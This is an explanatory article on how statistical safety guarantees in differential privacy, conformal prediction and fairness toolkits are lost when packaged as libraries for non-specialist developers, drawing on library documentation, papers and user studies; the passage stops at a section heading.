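# Risks of shipping statistical safety guarantees as libraries to non-specialist developers

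## Statistical guarantees and the libraries that package them

A statistical guarantee is a proved statement that, under stated conditions, some error, leak or failure stays below a stated level. Companies and universities have turned several kinds of guarantee into open-source libraries, so a programmer can add one to a product with a function call. One kind limits what published figures reveal about any one person, and another gives a stated chance that a prediction is right. The guarantee still depends on its conditions, but a library cannot always check them, and the programmer may not know they exist.

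An analyst who wants to publish the average of a sensitive column without revealing much about anyone in it might use Diffprivlib, a privacy library from IBM. This takes three lines of Python: import `mean`, load the data, and call `mean(data)`. *I inherently just trust that it works* (Song, Sarathy and colleagues, 2024) shows this call on the whole numbers from 10 to 15. The result is not private, even though no error stops the program and the returned value, 12.4856, is slightly off the true average of 12.5, as a private answer should be.

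The problem is how the function sets the amount of random noise. It needs a lower and an upper limit for the values, and the analyst gave none. IBM's *Source code for diffprivlib.tools.utils* shows that the function then uses the smallest and largest values in the data as the limits, scales the noise to the distance between them, and trims the answer to that range. The numbers 10 to 15 can therefore only produce an answer between 10 and 15. If the 15 is replaced with 1,000, the upper limit rises to 1,000, the noise grows about two hundredfold, and, by the same code's arithmetic, the answer is above 15 roughly four times in five. Anyone who knows the other five values and sees such an answer can be certain that the sixth is above 15.

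Diffprivlib does print a warning here about "additional privacy leakage", but the program keeps running. The warning goes away once the analyst passes any limits, even the minimum and maximum of the data, which leak just as much. *Diffprivlib* (Holohan, Mac Aonghusa and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the library, shows how to suppress the warning on a toy dataset by passing exactly the smallest and largest value in each column, though elsewhere it tells users to choose limits from knowledge of the subject and not from the data. An analyst who had fixed limits of 0 and 100 in advance would have got twenty times as much noise, so the faulty call also gives the better-looking number. The mistake is common. In the trial reported in *Evaluating the Usability of Differential Privacy Tools with Data Practitioners* (Ngong, Stenger and colleagues, 2024), all six people who used Diffprivlib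 got the private average wrong.

### A level and its conditions

Every statistical guarantee has two parts, a level and a list of conditions. The nominal level is the error rate, coverage or privacy loss that the software reports, and the actual level is the one that holds in use. The actual level is at least as good as the nominal one when the conditions hold. If they fail, no level is proven, but the software still reports the same number. In the opening case, the nominal privacy loss was 1, Diffprivlib's default, and the broken condition was that the limits must not come from the data.

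Ordinary bugs tend to produce visibly wrong output. A faulty sorting function returns a list out of order, and somebody notices. But a function meant to compute a private average returns a slightly wrong number whether or not it protects privacy, so nobody can detect the failure by looking at the result.

This matters more when the users are non-specialist developers, meaning programmers or data analysts who can call the library but could not derive or check its guarantee. Privacy libraries are designed with these users in mind. *Do I Get the Privacy I Need?* (Munilla Garrido, Near and colleagues, 2021) compared five of them and described their shared aim as abstracting the theory so that non-experts can build with it. Holohan and colleagues consider it a merit of their library that users can train a private model in two lines of code with the complexity "hidden from view", but this also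 hides some of the guarantee's conditions.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a randomised computation whose results barely change in probability when one person's data is added, removed or replaced. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. Formally, a computation M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

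Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) and delta (δ) measure the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values mean a stronger one. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.5, no output can be more than e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely with one version of a person's data as with another. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000. A nonzero δ allows outputs of very small probability to exceed this ratio. The opening case fails the definition at every value of ε, because if S is "an answer above 15", its probability is zero on one dataset and about 0.8 on the other.

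Neighbouring datasets differ in one person's data. Some libraries take this to mean that one record's value has changed, others that one record has been added or removed. For a histogram, the same noise gives twice the privacy loss under the first definition, because a person who moves from one bar to another changes two counts, while a person who joins or leaves changes only one. In OpenDP's *Aggregation* documentation, changing one record counts as two steps, a removal and an addition.

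The amount of noise depends on sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change a result before noise is added. For a result f that is a single number, this is the largest value of |f(D) − f(D′)| over all neighbouring datasets, including ones nobody has collected. The most common way to achieve DP for numbers is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random draw from the Laplace distribution. This distribution peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its width is set by the scale b, which is the sensitivity divided by ε. The density at distance x from the centre is proportional to e^(−x/b). One person can shift the centre by at most the sensitivity, so the density at any point changes by a factor of at most e^(sensitivity/b), which equals e^ε, as DP requires.

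A count has sensitivity 1, since one person can change it by at most one. A count at ε = 0.5 therefore needs noise of scale 1/0.5 = 2. Holohan and colleagues use these settings in their first code example, where a true value of 3 is returned as 5.84. At scale 2, half of the noisy counts fall within 1.4 of the true value and 95 per cent within 6. Because the noise does not grow with the dataset, it makes a count of 3 unreliable but has little effect on a count of 30,000.

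Sums and averages are harder. One person can change a sum by as much as the largest value that person could have, so someone has to limit the values before the calculation. When the number of people n is public and a record can only change its value, the sensitivity of an average is (upper limit − lower limit)/n, which is the formula in IBM's code. The formula is correct, but the opening case used the wrong limits. Munilla Garrido and colleagues describe two sound ways to get the limits. A developer can estimate them without looking at the data, or let a library estimate them privately, which uses up some of the privacy available for everything else.

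That last problem arises because privacy losses add up. Someone who asks the same noisy question many times can average the answers to reduce the noise. When an analyst publishes several DP results from one dataset, their ε values are added together, and the privacy budget is the maximum total allowed. Four counts with ε = 0.5 each have a total ε of 2, which raises the factor in the definition from 1.65 to 7.4. In a small example in OpenDP's documentation, the analyst divides a noisy sum by a noisy count to get an average, and the library reports the combined ε for the pair. The division adds nothing to the total ε, because a calculation on a DP result can't weaken its guarantee unless it uses the original data again.

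*Lessons Learned* (2022), a survey of differential privacy tools for industry, found that most of them only tallied the privacy budget (ε) spent, and that few, including OpenDP and Tumult Analytics, blocked further queries once the budget ran out. Diffprivlib's budget accountant raises an error when the budget is gone, but Song and colleagues note that its settings are all optional.

Four DP libraries come up most often in the evidence.

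- Diffprivlib is a general-purpose Python library that copies the look of NumPy and scikit-learn, the standard packages for numerical work and machine learning. Its maintainers now describe it as an introduction to the subject that they never meant for production use as it stands. They made this explicit in its front-page documentation after a critic showed them a draft of a blog post urging people to avoid it.
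- OpenDP is a community project led by Harvard University. Its users assemble a calculation from small parts, each with its own privacy accounting, and its contributors write mathematical proofs as part of code review. A call for an average without limits on the values stops with an error.
- Tumult Analytics produces DP statistics from large tables, through an interface modelled on the data tools Spark and Pandas. The US Census Bureau and the Wikimedia Foundation have used it. OpenDP (2025) took over its maintenance from the company Tumult Labs.
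- Opacus trains neural networks in PyTorch, a popular deep-learning framework. It uses DP-SGD, a method that limits each training example's influence on the model and adds noise at every step.

### Fairness toolkits

A fairness metric is a number that compares a model's decisions or errors between groups of people. Two common metrics are demographic parity, which holds when the model gives the favourable decision to the same share of each group, and equalised odds, which holds when the true-positive and false-positive rates are each the same in every group. A model can satisfy one without satisfying the other. Suppose 60 per cent of one group of loan applicants would repay and 30 per cent of another, and a lender uses a perfect model to approve exactly those who would repay. The model makes no errors in either group, so equalised odds holds, but it approves twice as large a share of the first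 group, so demographic parity fails.

IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) includes more than 71 fairness metrics and nine algorithms for reducing disparities, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022). IBM recommends the toolkit only for allocation and risk-assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes, such as sex or race, which is a much narrower range than what people build. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft Research and is now a community project, focuses on two harms: systems that withhold resources or opportunities from some groups, and systems that work worse for some groups.

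A fairness metric is a measurement on a sample, though people often read it as a guarantee. Suppose a team tests a model on 100 people from each of two groups, and the model approves 45 in each. The measured gap is zero, but the sampling error is about 14 percentage points either way (at 95 per cent confidence), so the result is compatible with a real gap of 14 points among the people the model will later judge. To get a guarantee, the team would need to add a confidence interval and the condition that the test sample is a random draw from those people. The misreading is understandable because a fairness score and a privacy loss both arrive as one number from one function call, and developers can't tell from the number that only the privacy loss is backed by a theorem.

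### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method that turns a model's output into a set of answers meant to contain the true one at a chosen rate. An image classifier might return "fox squirrel or grey fox" where it would otherwise have returned one label. The method sets the size of these sets from calibration data, a batch of labelled cases that the model did not see in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the guarantee for an error rate α and n calibration cases:

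1 − α ≤ Pr[true answer is in the set] ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With α = 0.1 and n = 500, the probability lies between 90 and 90.2 per cent. These bounds are unusually tight and hold however bad the underlying model is, though a poor model produces large, useless sets.

The level in the formula is marginal coverage, which is the rate at which prediction sets contain the truth, averaged over all cases and not within each group. A system can reach 90 per cent coverage overall with 95 per cent for four fifths of its users and 70 per cent for the rest. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration data and the new cases could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from one unchanging population meet this condition, but data that drift over time usually do not.

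MAPIE is a Python library that adds conformal prediction to any model with a scikit-learn interface. It covers classification, regression and time series. *Flexible and Systematic Uncertainty Estimation with Conformal Prediction via the MAPIE library* (Cordier, Blot and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a tool for designers, operators and regulators of AI systems. TorchCP does similar work for deep-learning models in PyTorch and is aimed at researchers. In *TorchCP*, Wei and Huang (2024) show what happens when a condition of the guarantee is broken. They generated an artificial time series whose test period differed from its training period, and asked for 90 per cent coverage. A standard conformal method achieved 80 per cent, while a method built for drifting data, available in the same library, achieved 91. Wei and Huang could see the shortfall because they had the true answers for the test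 period. A developer whose product runs on live data often gets those answers late or not at all.

### Five steps at which a guarantee can be lost

Several people handle a statistical guarantee between the mathematics and the public. It can be lost at any of five steps, and sound work at a later step does not restore it.

1. The theorem. Someone has to prove that the method reaches the level, under conditions that a real computer and real data can meet. The proof for the Laplace mechanism uses exact real numbers, while computers round. Rounding can leave traces in the noise that let an attacker confirm a guess about a person with certainty. Diffprivlib's authors published a remedy in 2021. According to a privacy engineer who blogs as Ted, in *Don't use diffprivlib*, they showed that it stopped one particular attack and never proved that the result satisfied DP, and a simple variant of the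 attack broke it three months later. Ted maintains a different DP library and declares the conflict of interest.

2. The algorithm. The procedure in the library has to be one that the theorem covers, at the level the user asked for. Cordier and colleagues list ten ways of building prediction intervals. Four have a proved coverage of at least 1 − α and three have no guarantee. The remaining three, among them the popular cross-validation method CV+, have a proved coverage of only 1 − 2α. A developer who asks for 90 per cent and picks CV+ holds a proof of 80, even if coverage in practice often comes out higher. In DP the neighbouring datasets cause a similar mismatch: Ted points out that Diffprivlib's average is valid only if records change their values, while the noise in its histogram is right only if people join or leave.

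3. The library code. The programmers who write the library have to carry out the algorithm without mistakes, on messy inputs as well as clean ones. Diffprivlib has a version of the average that skips missing values. Song and colleagues noticed that it leaves them out of the average but includes them in n when it works out the sensitivity. If half of 1,000 entries are blank, the function adds half the noise it should, and the actual ε is at least double the nominal one. The analyst has done nothing wrong.

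4. The developer's call. The person using the library has to supply correct settings and suitable data, as the analyst in the opening case did not. Here the library may be flawless and the guarantee still void. Trouble at this step is frequent: Mahankali and Hallett, in *Usability Issues in Differential Privacy Libraries*, sorted 2,021 reports from the public issue trackers of five projects, and misuse of the programming interface was the largest category, at 31.5 per cent. Running a conformal method on data that drift belongs here too.

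5. The published claim. Whoever describes the product to customers, regulators or the public has to state the level and the conditions that really apply. A company that reports 90 per cent marginal coverage as "right nine times out of ten for every user" has lost the guarantee at this last step, with everything before it in order. Researchers have used the phrase "privacy theater" for DP releases that keep their settings out of sight, because people may then believe in more protection than they get. A firm can run perfect code at ε = 10, where the definition permits a 22,000-fold change in probability, and call the product differentially private without saying anything false.

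## What the mathematics leaves to the developer

A guarantee can fail even when the theorem, code and settings are all correct, because the developer thinks the theorem covers more than it does. The *Conformal prediction* chapter of the documentation for marginaleffects, a statistics library for R, gives a simple example. Its simulation draws 25 random numbers, computes a 90 per cent confidence interval for the average of the distribution they came from, and repeats this 1,000 times. The interval contained the true average in 88 per cent of the runs, close to the nominal level, but it contained only 25 per cent of new observations. Users commonly expect that second figure to be 90 per cent too. A confidence interval describes where the average lies, so it narrows as data accumulate, while individual observations stay just as scattered.

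Conformal prediction does cover new observations. Its guarantee is still easy to over-read, for reasons that come out of the procedure itself.

### Split conformal prediction step by step

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used version of conformal prediction. Suppose a developer wants 90 per cent coverage from an image classifier that gives each possible label a probability, and has 100 labelled photographs that were not used to train it.

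1. Score. For each of the 100 photographs, the developer computes one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A fox squirrel that the classifier called a fox squirrel with probability 0.7 scores 0.3. A high score means the classifier was badly wrong.
2. Calibration quantile. The developer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so the 91st. Say its value is 0.85.
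3. Prediction set. For a new photograph, the set includes every label that would score 0.85 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the classifier gives fox squirrel 0.55, grey fox 0.25 and marmot 0.12, the set is "fox squirrel or grey fox".

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 100, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. It therefore falls at or below the 91st calibration score with probability 91/101, or 0.901, and whenever it does, the set contains the true label. This proof does not require the classifier to be accurate. The same reasoning gives the inequality from the previous section for any n and α, with coverage between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

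The lower bound requires exchangeable data, and Angelopoulos and Bates state it for the most familiar special case, independent draws from one distribution. The developer also has to choose the classifier and the score before looking at the calibration data. A classifier trained on the 100 calibration photographs would do unusually well on them, so the threshold would be too low and the sets too small. The upper bound requires scores without ties.

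The "n + 1" is easy to forget. A developer who leaves it out and uses the 90th of 100 calibration scores gets coverage of 90/101, or 89.1 per cent, which hardly matters. With ten scores, the same mistake means using the ninth instead of the tenth, and coverage falls from 91 per cent to 82.

The probability in the inequality is an average over everything random in the procedure, including who the new case is and which 100 photographs are in the calibration set. A developer with one product and one calibration set can misread both the average over cases and the average over calibration sets.

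### Averages over people

The system described earlier has 90 per cent coverage overall, but 95 per cent for four fifths of its users and 70 per cent for the rest. Among 10,000 users, its prediction sets miss the truth for 400 of the 8,000 people in the larger group and 600 of the 2,000 in the smaller one, so a member of the smaller group is six times as likely to get a wrong set. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which the sets always contain the truth for nine tenths of the population and never for the remaining tenth, which still gives 90 per cent coverage overall.

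This happens because the same threshold applies to every case. Where the model is weak, true answers get high scores, so more of them exceed the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the basic procedure tends to cover too few of the hard cases and too many of the easy ones. In another of the marginaleffects examples, a straight line fitted to curved data gave intervals with 95.3 per cent coverage overall, but the misses were concentrated at the two ends, where the line fitted worst.

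Experts in the fields that use the method also misread it. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman collected four misconceptions from papers on medical AI, starting with the belief that the method measures uncertainty for each individual. She cites a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that recommended conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". The 90 per cent guarantee applies to the population of patients, but the confusion is natural because the procedure computes each patient's set from that patient's own data and the sets differ in size.

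No method can close this gap completely. Duchi's *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* recounts Vladimir Vovk's proof that coverage for every individual input is impossible without assumptions about the data. For inputs on a continuous scale, a method that achieved this would have to return infinitely long intervals at least 90 per cent of the time. This is roughly because no calibration case matches a new patient exactly, so the data can't rule out that patients just like this one behave differently.

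The developer can reach 90 per cent coverage within every group by running the calibration separately for each group and giving each its own threshold. This requires choosing the groups in advance, knowing which group each new person belongs to, and having enough labelled cases from each. People at the intersection of two groups get no guarantee unless the developer makes them a group too.

A related method calibrates separately for each true answer, which matters most when one answer is rare. If 2 per cent of scans show cancer, a system could leave cancer out of the prediction set for all of those scans and still reach 98 per cent coverage. With separate calibration, the developer can ask for 95 per cent coverage among the cancers alone, but 1,000 calibration scans would provide only about 20 cancers for setting the threshold.

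### Averages over calibration sets

Most developers calibrate once and leave the threshold in place, but the inequality holds on average over all the calibration sets they might have drawn. Any particular set can contain too many easy cases by chance, and the threshold is then too low for as long as the product runs.

Vovk also showed that if the cases are independent draws and the scores have no ties, the coverage a developer actually gets follows a Beta distribution. For 100 calibration cases and a 90 per cent target, it is Beta(91, 10), with a mean of 0.901 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. So 45 per cent of these developers have actual coverage below 90 per cent, and about one in eighteen has coverage below 85 per cent. The software reports 90 per cent to all of them, so none can tell from it whether their actual coverage is lower. With 1,000 calibration cases, about the number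 Angelopoulos and Bates recommend, coverage typically falls between 88 and 92 per cent.

In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue that the guarantee, as people usually cite it, describes a clinic that recalibrates on fresh data before each round of use, and that no clinic can do this. They are responding to advocates who often say that the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, which sounds ideal for medicine, where labelled data are scarce.

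In one study, researchers tested how much coverage varies between calibrations. Their model had to sort microscope images of colon tissue into nine types. They trained it on 10,000 images, calibrated it many times with 10, 50 or 200 others, and measured the coverage after each calibration. Average coverage was above the 90 per cent target, as the theorem requires. But with ten calibration images, 19 per cent of the calibrations gave coverage below 85 per cent, and this shortfall disappeared only with 200 images.

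The result matches the theory. With ten calibration cases, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, and the chance that it covers less than 85 per cent of new cases is 0.85^10, or 19.7 per cent. The critique is therefore of the phrase "any size", not of the theorem. The phrase is true, but the guarantee is of little use when the calibration set is very small. With a 90 per cent target and eight cases or fewer, the formula requires a score ranked higher than any available (the ninth-lowest of eight, for example), so the guarantee holds only if every set includes every possible label.

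One response is to use bounds that hold given the calibration data in hand. Such a bound gives a level of coverage and a degree of confidence that this particular calibration reached it. Kladny and colleagues consider one such bound informative only for very large calibration sets, which seems too harsh. By the same formula, a developer with 100 calibration cases can be 94.5 per cent confident of at least 85 per cent coverage, which is useful for many products, though perhaps not for a cancer clinic. Duchi proves sharper bounds, including some for groups, and shows that they are close to the best any method can achieve.

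A developer who wants confidence in the full 90 per cent has to set a higher threshold. With 100 cases, using the 96th score instead of the 91st gives at least 90 per cent coverage in 97.6 per cent of calibrations, but makes the prediction sets larger. With fewer than 29 cases, even the highest score can't give 95 per cent confidence of that coverage. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) offer a guarantee of this kind for a single calibration, with open software that works alongside the common conformal libraries. They were motivated by aircraft design, where engineers want an error estimate for each region of the airframe but have few simulations of any one region.

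All these bounds need independent draws, a stricter condition than exchangeability. Calibrating groups separately also makes coverage more variable, because each group has fewer cases. If 20 of the 100 calibration cases come from the smaller group, that group's coverage follows Beta(19, 2). Its standard deviation is about 0.06, twice that for calibration on all 100 cases, and the chance of coverage falling below 85 per cent rises from 5.5 per cent to nearly 18.

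Sceptics can also overstate the limits of conformal prediction. Hullman lists as a misconception the claim that it can only give guarantees averaged over people and calibration sets, which is true of the simplest procedure but not of the field as a whole. Kladny and colleagues mostly avoid this mistake by limiting their argument to split conformal prediction and naming several related methods to which it does not generally apply.

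### When new cases stop resembling the old ones

The ranking argument fails if the new case does not come from the same source as the calibration data. Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. Suppose the group with 70 per cent coverage grows from a fifth of the users to half. Overall coverage falls from 90 per cent to 82.5 per cent, although the model and each user's chance of a correct set are unchanged. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a hospital that calibrates on equal numbers of infants and adults and then uses the system on patients who are 95 per cent adults.

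Time series violate the condition in another way. Today's temperature resembles yesterday's, so shuffling the days would produce a record unlike real weather. A threshold set on data from a calm spring can be too low for a stormy autumn. The shortfall that Wei and Huang measured came from such a series.

People can also break the condition by reacting to the system. A bank that calibrates a fraud detector on last year's payments has a sample of what fraudsters did before the detector existed. Once the detector starts to block payments, fraudsters switch to the kinds that get through. The bank could not have collected calibration data on this new behaviour in advance, because the detector caused it. Honest job applicants can have the same effect when they learn what a CV filter rewards.

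Two of the misconceptions on Hullman's list concern shifts in the data. The conformal score measures how badly a particular label fits the model's prediction, but some papers describe it as a measure of how strange a new patient is, as if it would detect a change in the population. It can miss such a change because a model can assign high confidence to the wrong label for a kind of patient missing from its training data, and that label then gets a low score. Other papers present the newer methods for shifting data as if they worked without further assumptions.

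Those assumptions depend on the method. Weighted conformal prediction handles a changed mix by giving more weight to calibration cases that have become more common. In the example with the growing group, each calibration case from that group would get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each case from the other group would get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. This restores the average coverage if the developer knows the new mix and the relation between inputs and answers has stayed the same. A fraud detector fails the second condition because a kind of payment that looked innocent last year may be fraudulent now.

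For gradual drift, a developer can give recent cases more weight than old ones. The theorem behind this says that coverage is at least

1 − α − 2 Σ wᵢεᵢ

where wᵢ is the normalised weight of calibration case i, and εᵢ is the distance between the distribution it came from and the current one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every εᵢ is 0.05, the guaranteed level drops from 90 per cent to about 80. Nobody knows the εᵢ exactly, as Angelopoulos and Bates acknowledge, so the developer has to guess how fast the world is changing. Discounting old data also makes coverage less stable. If the weights shrink by 1 per cent with each step into the past, even a very long record is worth only about 200 equally weighted cases. According to Hullman, the least demanding method she knows of still requires the developer to specify which kinds of shift it should withstand.

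When a condition of the guarantee fails, coverage is no longer proven, but it may still hold. A reader of Hullman's post who predicts health insurance claims had expected Covid to disrupt the intervals, but reported that coverage stayed good. This is one person's account, and the reader could check coverage only because the actual claims eventually came in.

### Fairness metrics that cannot all agree

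With fairness toolkits, the misreading starts earlier, because the developer must first choose which metric to compute. This choice matters because some metrics conflict mathematically.

Suppose a lender's model screens 1,000 applicants from group A, 500 of whom would repay, and 1,000 from group B, 200 of whom would repay. The lender wants the model to have the same precision, 0.8, and the same miss rate, 0.2, in both groups. Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay, and the miss rate is the share of creditworthy applicants the model rejects.

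In group A, 500 people would repay and the model approves 400 of them. For a precision of 0.8, it must also approve 100 of the 500 who would default, a false positive rate of 0.2. In group B, 200 people would repay and the model approves 160 of them. For the same precision, it can approve only 40 of the 800 who would default, a false positive rate of 0.05. A would-be defaulter in group A is therefore four times as likely to get a loan as one in group B.

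The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general identity in 2017, in work on tools that predict reoffending. With p for the base rate, here the share who would repay, it reads:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If the base rates differ between groups, a model with equal precision and equal miss rates must have unequal false positive rates, unless it never approves a defaulter. Retraining cannot change this. The lender could raise group B's false positive rate to 0.2, but the model would then approve 160 defaulters and 160 good applicants, so its precision in that group would drop to 0.5.

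In the lending case, each metric corresponds to a reasonable complaint. Applicants who would repay care about equal miss rates, while a lender who wants an approval to mean the same thing in both groups cares about equal precision. A toolkit can compute all of these metrics, but the developer has to judge whose complaint counts most, given the product and the people it affects.

### The four-fifths rule

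Many developers take both the metric and the passing mark from American employment law. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact if the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If an employer hires 30 per cent of male applicants and 21 per cent of female applicants, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

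*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how computer scientists turned this rule of thumb into a metric called "disparate impact", which is also the name of the legal doctrine. The metric dropped the employment context and replaced the most-selected group with the majority group, although the two are not always the same.

Watkins and colleagues looked at seven fairness toolkits as they stood in February 2022, and six suggested an 80 per cent threshold. Audit-AI's documentation called 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law. Aequitas also applied a band from 0.8 to 1.25 to metrics the 80 per cent rule was never meant for, including false positive rates. Only Fairlearn suggested no threshold. One data scientist who looked there for a passing mark and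 found none used the 80 per cent from AIF360 instead.

The objection is that no court decides a case this way. Under the statutory test described in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a complainant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact. According to Watkins and colleagues, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, and courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance.

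Even choosing which population to use for comparison takes legal judgement. If women say that a fire service in Brooklyn hires too few of them, the relevant population might be Brooklyn or all of New York City, and courts have rejected cases over this choice. A developer who loads a dataset into a toolkit has already chosen a population, perhaps without noticing.

The federal government is withdrawing the guidelines. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on the law, concluded in June 2026 that they are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race to avoid liability. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to them from its hiring rules soon afterwards. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC scheduled its final withdrawal for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. It stresses that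 the statute still imposes liability for disparate impact, which private plaintiffs and states can enforce.

A developer who relies on the ratio therefore faces legal risk in two ways. A passing score was never a defence in court, and on the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, an employer who adjusts a hiring model to change its racial balance is discriminating on purpose. Yet many toolkits include a technique, the "disparate impact remover", that alters the data to raise the ratio.

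### Chance and choice in a passing score

Small samples make the ratio unreliable. Suppose an employer selects 10 of 50 applicants from one group and 50 of 200 from another. The rates are 20 and 25 per cent, and the ratio is exactly 0.80. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.44 to 1.46, so the data are compatible with a process that selects the smaller group at anywhere from less than half to almost one and a half times the rate of the larger one. One more selection from the smaller group would raise the ratio to 0.88, and one fewer would lower it to 0.72. The definitions also disagree about this case. A ratio of 0.80 passes under the guidelines, which flag only ratios below four fifths, but fails under the computer scientists' formula, which also flags a ratio of exactly four fifths.

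With samples of this size, a process that selects both groups at a true rate of 25 per cent would produce a ratio below 0.8 about one time in five, and a process with a true ratio of 0.7 would produce a ratio of 0.8 or more about one time in three. Large samples cause the opposite problem. If an employer selects 23 per cent of 5,000 applicants from one group and 25 per cent of 20,000 from another, the ratio is 0.92, well above 0.8, but chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand. A court that relies on significance tests could see evidence of a disparity where the toolkit reports a pass.

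A developer can also choose what to report. Here are six metrics for the lender's model, each of which passes if it falls between 0.8 and 1.25.

| Metric | Group A | Group B | Ratio, B to A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Fail |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Pass |
| Miss rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Pass |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Fail |
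| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.15 | Pass |
| Error rate | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.40 | Fail |

All six rows describe the same 2,000 decisions. The last two contain the same information, since the error rate is one minus the accuracy, but one passes and the other fails. Watkins and colleagues point out that the four-fifths ratio has the same weakness. If a firm accepts 98 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.92, but the second group's rejection rate is five times the first's.

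A developer who computes all six metrics and publishes the three that pass has stated nothing false. Someone who tries metrics until one looks acceptable, and then stops, can end up with the same report without intending to mislead. Developers can also choose among test samples. If the process with a true ratio of 0.7 passes on one sample in three, a developer who draws three samples and keeps the best result will have a pass about 70 per cent of the time. A reader can correct for this only if the developer discloses every metric, grouping and sample they tried.

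## Controlled studies of programmers using privacy libraries

Developers who use a differential privacy library usually have to supply the sensitivity (the most that one person's data can change the result), either directly or through limits on the values. Two trials published in 2024 tested whether programmers given a dataset, a library and a time limit produced private results. Both found the most violations among users of Diffprivlib, which was also the library people found easiest to use.

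### An hour with an unfamiliar library

Ngong and colleagues recruited 24 data practitioners in the United States and assigned six to each of four Python libraries: Diffprivlib, OpenDP, Tumult Analytics and PipelineDP. Each group had three experts in differential privacy and three novices. None had used their assigned library before, so everyone began with a short handout on differential privacy and a tutorial with working examples. During the tasks they could search Google and the library's documentation, but not sites such as Stack Overflow.

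The data were invented records of visits to a restaurant over one week. Participants had an hour to compute, for each weekday, the number of visits, the total time visitors spent there, and the average time. They had a privacy budget of ε = 1.2 to divide among the tasks. The researchers counted a task as complete if the code ran and gave output in the right format. To be correct, the result also had to satisfy differential privacy and be about as accurate as the researchers' own solution.

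All six Diffprivlib users completed all three tasks but got the totals and averages wrong. OpenDP users took nearly 30 minutes on average for the first task, and none finished the totals or averages, but everything they finished was correct. Tumult Analytics users took less than 15 minutes for the first task, completed most of the tasks, and got all of those right. PipelineDP users also completed most tasks, with a few mistakes.

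The Diffprivlib failures all occurred because participants added up the times in Pandas, the usual Python package for tables, and then used Diffprivlib only to add noise, which meant they had to state the sensitivity themselves. The sensitivity of a count is one, which is easy to guess. For a total, the analyst has to choose a maximum visit length and cut longer visits down to it (a step called clipping) before adding up the times, which none of the six managed to do.

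Suppose an analyst allocates a third of the budget to the totals, so ε = 0.4, but keeps the sensitivity of 1 from the counting task. The noise then has a scale of 1/0.4 = 2.5 minutes. A guest who stayed for an hour changes the total by 60 minutes, which can change the probability of an answer by a factor of e^(60/2.5) = e^24, or about 26 billion. The actual ε is therefore at least 24, rather than the nominal 0.4. A sensitivity of 60 would protect this guest, but without clipping, a ten-hour visit would still raise the actual ε to 4.

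Diffprivlib printed no warning about any of this. Pandas had already reduced the data to five totals, which don't show how much any one guest contributed, so the library had to rely on the analyst's figure for the sensitivity. Ted, the privacy engineer who criticised Diffprivlib, complains that its users can publish data that leaks information about people "without noticing". The six participants would have done this with real data.

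One expert set the count's sensitivity to one after finding that the same visitor rarely appeared more than once in a day. Sensitivity depends on the most that any one person could contribute, so this choice underprotects the rare repeat visitor, even though an analyst would normally be right to ignore rare cases. The study itself accepted a sensitivity of one for counts, which protects a single visit but not a regular who comes on all five weekdays.

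Noise can also hide mistakes that have nothing to do with privacy. Another expert, using PipelineDP, grouped the visits by text labels for the days, but the data used whole numbers, so the true counts were all zero. The participant attributed the strange output to noise and moved on.

### Satisfaction and correctness

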